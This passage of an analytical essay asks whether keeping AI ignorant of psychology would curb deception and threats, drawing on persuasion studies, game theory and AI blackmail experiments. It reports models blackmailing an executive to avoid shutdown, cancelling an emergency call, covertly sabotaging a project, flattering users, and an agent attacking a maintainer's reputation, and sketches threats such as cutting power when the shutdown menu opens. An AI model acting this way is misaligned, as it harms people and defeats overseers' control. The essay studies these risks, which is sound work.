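Something similar has since happened in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it, because the model had become far too flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

All these language models had already learned a lot about people from human text. Approval training didn't have to teach them what flattery is, only that it would be rewarded. To single out the one user in fifty who was susceptible, a model also had to recognise signs of susceptibility in what people wrote. So the later results are good evidence that approval training can lead a model to misuse psychological knowledge, but weak evidence of how fast it would teach an ignorant system to mislead. The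 robot hand, which learned a crude trick, is better evidence on that point.

### Who sees the failures

*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of how AI might persuade people, notes that a system can produce many messages and select the most persuasive, like someone with a team of speechwriters choosing the speech that seems most likely to move the audience. But to choose before anyone has seen the messages, the system has to predict how people will react, which requires a model of human psychology.

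Suppose one in 1,000 false explanations would satisfy a particular reviewer. A system that could predict her reactions perfectly would discard the failures privately and show her only one that works. An ignorant system would have to try the explanations on her, which would take 1,000 attempts on average, and she would raise the alarm after three or four.

Psychological knowledge lets a system practise where nobody can see it, which seems to be the most important thing such knowledge adds to trial and error. An ignorant system can practise only on people, so it is most dangerous where its failures look innocent. The robot hand's failed grasps looked like ordinary clumsiness, and nobody is alarmed when a reviewer rejects a mediocre design. A failed attempt to talk an engineer into disabling a safeguard is much harder to overlook.

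### What understanding people adds to persuasion

Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much a system gains from knowing whom it is talking to. The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

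| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

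The AI's lead came mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

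*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, measured the effect of personal tailoring in tests of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the strongest models moved opinion by around ten percentage points, but giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it about a quarter more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

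However, Francesco Salvi and colleagues got a different result in 2025, when they had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 80% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. The debates were short and highly structured, which may have left less room to persuade by presenting a lot of information.

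Making many claims might work because it makes up for not knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of several explanations that they can't distinguish with their data. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 5% chance of changing the listener's mind. Twelve claims would then succeed 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), and 37 claims would succeed 85% of the time. A persuader who knew the listener well enough to raise the chance to 15% per claim would need only 12 claims to do as well.

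If that is roughly how persuasion works, an AI that knows only engineering could still persuade a reviewer by making a large number of technical claims. The claims would not have to be true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and how strongly people felt the AI had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. Changing someone's mind with good evidence is not manipulation, but giving a reviewer more claims than anyone has time to check bypasses her judgement, whether or not the system understands her.

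The persuasion studies can't show how an ignorant system would do, because every model in them had learned from human text. A model that isn't told a listener's age and politics still knows about people in general, including which facts about a policy they tend to care about. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, it raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7. It had instructions to use concrete facts about what donations achieve, but people also rated it as more empathetic than the fundraisers. A system that knew nothing about pity might not have known which facts to mention.

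Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a short-lived effect is enough if a system needs only one approval.

### What ignorance would prevent

Ignorance gives the most protection when a system has to succeed on its first attempt and failure would expose it. Suppose an engineer finds that an AI has copied files it had no reason to touch, and asks it why. An AI that understands her can offer an explanation that fits what she already believes and makes further questions feel unnecessary. An ignorant one may think of many explanations but has no good way to choose among them. It would have the same difficulty winning a particular employee's trust, or predicting whether a team would shut it down for misbehaving. Kumar and Garrabrant worried most about cases like these, and they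 seem to be right about them.

If a system gets many attempts and people react to each one, ignorance only delays deception and manipulation. The delay depends on how quickly the system gets feedback. If it needs 100,000 reactions to learn what people fail to catch, ten reviewers who each judge 50 designs a day would take 200 days to supply them. A chatbot with a million users who each rate one answer a day would have them in under three hours. A sealed engineering system could stay fairly harmless for the length of a project, while a popular product would learn what people fail to catch before anyone had measured how ignorant it was.

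Developers can lengthen the delay by having machines check whatever they can, keeping reviewers' verdicts out of training, and bringing in reviewers who have not seen earlier versions. They could also limit how much the system may write. A cap on length and speed removed the AI's entire advantage over coached debaters, and it would work whether or not the system understands people.

The most useful precaution may be to study failures before fixing them. If an ignorant system is drifting towards deception, its first deceptions will probably be clumsy because it knows little about people. It might, for example, hover a hand in front of a camera to look successful. A team can treat this as an early warning and ask why the system gained anything by looking successful. If the team just fixes each deception as a bug and tries again, it is selecting for deceptions it can't see.

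## Could an ignorant system make effective threats?

A system that is bad at misleading people might still be able to frighten them. A threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they comply, and it can work without any false statements.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) is the classic study of threats. For a threat to work, the target has to value what it stands to lose, understand the message, and believe that the harm will follow if it refuses but not if it complies. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the household will find him easier to believe.

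The man would suffer far more than the household, yet his threat can work. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that a credible threat need not hurt the target more than the person who carries it out, contrary to common belief. He describes three ways to make a threat believable: giving up the ability to back down, changing one's own future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A computer is well suited to the first. An AI could set a program to wipe a company's backups at midnight unless a payment arrives, then delete its own access to the program. An engineer could read the code and see that the AI could no longer stop the wipe.

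In the simplest model, the target complies when

*c* < *p* × *h*,

where *c* is the cost of complying, *h* is the size of the harm, and *p* is the probability that the harm follows a refusal. If *h* is 100, *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 20, refusing costs 30 on average, so the target gives in.

This assumes that complying prevents the harm. If the target thinks the harm will come anyway with probability *q*, the condition becomes *c* < (*p* − *q*) × *h*. In the example, the threat fails once *q* exceeds 0.1. Ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand money, seem to understand this, since many will unlock a sample file for free to show that paying works.

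### What an ignorant system could guess

A system that knew nothing about psychology could still make a reasonable guess at *h*. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* summarises an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that agents with many different goals will all find power useful and therefore pursue it. Survival and resources are useful for the same reason. Thorstad doubts that the theorems meant to support this argument succeed. The argument is usually about what an AI would want, but an AI could apply the same reasoning to people. Whoever runs its computer presumably has goals, and so would rather stay alive and keep the computer.

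This model of people is crude but often right. It would fail with a hunger striker or a parent who runs into a burning house, and it leaves out shame. A system that relied on it would threaten money, equipment and lives, but would threaten a reputation only if it saw that the reputation brought in money.

The system also needs a way to deliver the threat, but it could do this without language, as a dog does when it growls. For example, if the system cut the power for a minute whenever an engineer opened the shutdown menu, she would probably understand by the third time.

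### Why people refuse

The simple model leaves out how much people hate giving in to a bully. If that adds 15 to the cost of complying in the worked example, the total is 35, more than the 30 for refusing, so the target refuses. A system that left out this cost would have expected the threat to succeed.

Economists have measured something similar with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Colin Camerer's *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003) reports that responders in these experiments rarely reject offers of 40 to 50% of the sum, but reject offers below 20% about half the time. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 values the satisfaction of refusing at more than $2.

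A system could not work out from game theory alone how much people will give up to reject an offer, because this differs between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average offer was only 26% of the total, yet responders rejected one offer in 21. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often rejected offers of more than half.

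Two other results suggest that resentment may be weak protection against a dangerous AI. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) played the game in north-east India for sums of up to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' pay. As the stakes rose, the rejection rate for proportionally similar offers fell almost to zero. Sally Blount (1995) found that the smallest offer people would accept from a chance device was less than half the smallest they would accept from a self-interested person. Resentment therefore seems to depend on seeing a selfish intention behind the offer, and people may or may not see one behind a machine's demand.

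A system that ignored resentment could also overcome it by accident, by making a larger threat. In the worked example, raising the harm from 100 to 117 makes the target comply again, if she believes the larger threat as readily as the smaller one. Ignorance of resentment therefore protects people mainly when the threat would otherwise have been only just large enough to work.

People also refuse as a matter of policy, and a system could learn why through self-play, without any knowledge of psychology. If paying 20 now invites one more demand for 20 later, complying costs 40 in total, so a target who thinks ahead refuses. Policy may explain part of the decline in ransomware payments. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that 85% of its clients' cases ended in payment in early 2019 and 25% in late 2024. Better backups also helped, by reducing *h*.

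A system that made many threats would learn about resentment from the refusals. A single refusal would show that something was missing from its model, and about 100 attempts would be enough to estimate the refusal rate to within ten percentage points. But people usually notice a threat, so a system under any supervision would be unlikely to get 100 attempts.

### Extortion in four numbers

A program can extort without representing its victim at all. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this for the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

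One of Press and Dyson's programs bases each move only on the previous round. If both players cooperated, it cooperates again with probability 11/13. If it cooperated and the other player defected, it cooperates with probability 1/2. If it defected and the other player cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/26. If both defected, it defects again. Against someone who always cooperates, it cooperates in an average of 7 rounds out of 11. The program then averages 3.73 points a round and the other player 1.91.

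Each player would get 1 point if both always defected. The program gets 2.73 points more than that, and the victim gets 0.91 more, exactly a third as much. That ratio holds in the long run whatever the victim does, so a victim who wants only points cannot do better than cooperating every time. The program needs only four probabilities to convey the threat and carry it out.

In 2014 Christian Hilbe and colleagues tested programs of this type on people. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous programs did. People refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own scores and lowered the extortioner's even more. So mechanical extortion works on people, but resentment makes it less profitable. It also needs many rounds with the same victim and rules that don't limit how often the program can punish.

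### The blackmail experiments

Most of the evidence on threats by capable AI systems comes from a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 language models control of an email account at a fictional company. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, but nobody told the models to blackmail him.

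The table shows how often some of the models did so in 100 runs. In the first condition, the model also had instructions to promote American interests, and both the company and the replacement system had other aims. In the second, the model had no such instructions, and its replacement shared its goals.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals (%) | Replacement only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
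| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

No model blackmailed Kyle when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. Instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic revised the scenario until its own models were likely to misbehave, and made every honest alternative look hopeless. The emails also put the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have prompted the models to connect them. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it labeled the situation real and 6.5% of those where it labeled it a test.

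In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 got leverage over Kyle from an email exchange. A woman had told him that she had found his blue tie under her bed, and he had replied angrily that she must never write to his work address. The model inferred that he was married and hiding an affair. It then wrote to him about his "personal considerations", without mentioning the affair, and gave him seven minutes to respond. To make this threat, it had to know that people hide affairs, that Kyle would recognise the hint, and that a vague message would be easier to deny later.

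An ignorant system would have taken the emails to be about a mislaid piece of clothing. It could still have learned from them that Kyle was in charge of the shutdown at five o'clock. It might also have guessed that the company wanted its email archive, because the company was paying to store it, and threatened to delete the archive.

Ignorance would therefore prevent blackmail over secrets but not threats to destroy things. That is still useful, because developers can protect an archive with backups and access limits, but neither protects a secret that someone has already read.

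Some models did the harm without threatening it first. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told Kyle's wife about the affair in a message that posed as an automated company alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole staff. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reconsider. The agent knew enough about people to attack a reputation, but it used that knowledge badly. By publishing first, it gave up most of its leverage, because the volunteer could no longer avoid the harm by complying.

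Anthropic's most extreme scenario did not involve a threat either. Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived, but it shows a limit of keeping a system ignorant of psychology, because a system only needs to know that people need oxygen to see that cancelling the call would remove Kyle as an obstacle.

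### Did the models learn blackmail from human text?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Anthropic's later training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than accidentally rewarding the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that the email scenario provided. In an unfamiliar setting, the model apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Kutasov and colleagues think it had probably learned this from science fiction. Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

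The evidence for this is suggestive. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

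But good stories might reduce blackmail even if bad stories didn't cause it. A better test is to remove the bad stories. Tice and colleagues did this by filtering out discussion of AI, and misaligned answers fell by only about a third. However, they did not test blackmail, and their filter left in all the novels and court reports about people blackmailing one another.

Training without human text would remove all these examples and the knowledge of what an affair is. It would also rule out the most effective remedies Kutasov and colleagues found. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well as 85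 million tokens of direct practice. A system that knew nothing about people could not learn from any of this. If it discovered by trial and error that threats work, as a program can in the prisoner's dilemma, its developers would have fewer ways to teach it not to make them.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in these tests. Haiku 4.5's result is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models that didn't have this training.

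Newer tests have also found models that act in secret instead of making threats. Lynch and colleagues put each model in charge of a fictional research project it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job, its colleagues would notice and restart the job, so it secretly replaced a file with zeros. Only one of the other 11 models hid an intervention, and it did so in a single run. Predicting that people will restart a cancelled job requires very little psychology, and sabotage, unlike a threat, doesn't require telling anyone about it.

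### Threats against the system

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant worried about threats made against an AI, rather than by one, when the AI cares about what people value but has poor security. Suppose an AI runs a city's electricity grid and cares about the residents. A hostile system could demand half the city's power and threaten to poison the water if the AI refuses. An AI that cared only about keeping the voltage steady would have no reason to give in to this threat.

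Ignorance protects the grid here, since an AI can't care about residents it has no concept of. But the hostile system could threaten the grid instead, or make the same threat to the mayor, who cares about the residents regardless. Keeping human values out of an AI removes one target for extortion, which matters most when the AI controls something no human could hand over.

Baumann replied that any actor with goals faces this danger, whether or not it has a bug. Another critic thought the argument conflicted with the aim of alignment, because an AI either shares people's values, which others can then use against it, or does not share them, which is worse. Someone answered that an AI with the right values might still respond to threats in the wrong way, and that designers should try to contain such a mistake. The critic replied that people want an AI to be cautious with momentous decisions,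 so one that surrendered a great deal without consulting them would not be aligned in the first place.

The critic seems right that a fully aligned AI would consult people. But Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with systems that their makers got slightly wrong, and such a system might care about people and still give in too easily.

### Giving extortionists a decoy

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposes a way for an agent to keep its values and make threats against them less harmful. The idea goes back to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent large-scale suffering.)

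In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice prepares by giving herself a second, meaningless goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If she cares about this enough, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, so the method does not stop extortion. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her.

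Alice has to choose the strength of the new goal carefully. Suppose she assigns her death a disutility of 100 and would think Bob has a 0.3 probability of carrying out either threat. If she also assigns the sphere a disutility of 100, she will pay up to 30 in either case, and Bob has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. If she assigns it only 50, she will pay no more than 15 to prevent it, so Bob will do better by threatening her life. If she assigns it 200, she will pay up to 60, which makes extorting her more profitable.

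The goal must also concern something that hardly ever happens by itself, or it will distract her from everything else. And it must be separate from what she already values. If she chose "prevent murder", Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her.

The hardest part may be convincing Bob that Alice cares about the sphere. He chooses his threat based on what he believes she cares about, so if he thinks the sphere is a trick, he will threaten her life instead. Once she does care about spheres, she has a reason to keep it secret, so she should announce the change before she makes it. This might be easier for an AI than for a person, since its makers could build in the surrogate goal from the start and let others inspect it.

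Baumann later identified private information as an obstacle. The two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, so Alice can't set the strength of her new goal precisely. She might also adopt yet another goal to protect the spheres. Baumann thinks she could avoid this by committing to her new values.

Researchers have since tested the idea by trying to make language model agents treat a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to spend the same money on hurting the person they worked for. Further training, or extra program steps around the model, achieved this more precisely than instructions in a prompt. The results suggest that developers could build such a decoy, but don't show that a hostile system would accept it. If the decoy worked, developers would have less reason to keep human values out of an AI just to protect it from extortion.

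### Indifference or a near miss

Kumar and Garrabrant say that the worst outcomes of a bug depend on the information in models of humans. Bensinger illustrated this by comparing two very powerful systems. One has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would probably kill everyone by taking the resources people need. The other's goal is a slightly wrong version of something like human happiness. Because that goal concerns what happens in human brains, the system's mistakes could look more like torture than extinction.

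Baumann thought it unclear whether the second system, often called a *near miss*, would cause more suffering on average than a paperclip maximiser. A paperclip maximiser would have no qualms about threatening others with whatever they feared most, including torture, while a near miss might. He agreed that a near miss was more likely to do something terrible to minds in pursuit of its goal, but thought it might be compassionate enough to hold back or to make sure that the minds felt no pain.

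This is hard to settle, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an indifferent system makes 1,000 threats and carries out 1% of them, causing 100 units of suffering each time, or 1,000 units in total. A near miss that makes no threats, but has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 units through its mistaken goal, is equally bad on average. Nobody can estimate any of these figures to within a factor of ten, and a modest change in one of them would change which system is worse.

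Bensinger's side lacks evidence about how capable systems with slightly wrong values behave. The flipped sign in GPT-2's training produced only obscene text, which doesn't show whether such a system would keep its aversion to suffering.

Baumann's side lacks evidence that a near miss would threaten people less. The models in the blackmail experiments had all learned a great deal about human values, and some of them called blackmail unethical just before they attempted it. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4 leaked company secrets in 57% of test runs when its instructions were to serve American interests, and in 2% when they were to put ethical principles first. Values can evidently restrain a model, at least when its instructions emphasise them. No experiment has compared these models with a system that has no human values.

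Both sides also compare systems by what they care about, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal limits what a system knows. A paperclip maximiser that understood people could choose its threats as shrewdly as a human extortionist, but one that knew nothing about them would have to guess what they feared, and could not threaten torture without some idea of what torture is. Baumann's objection is therefore much stronger against an indifferent system that has learned about people after being switched on.
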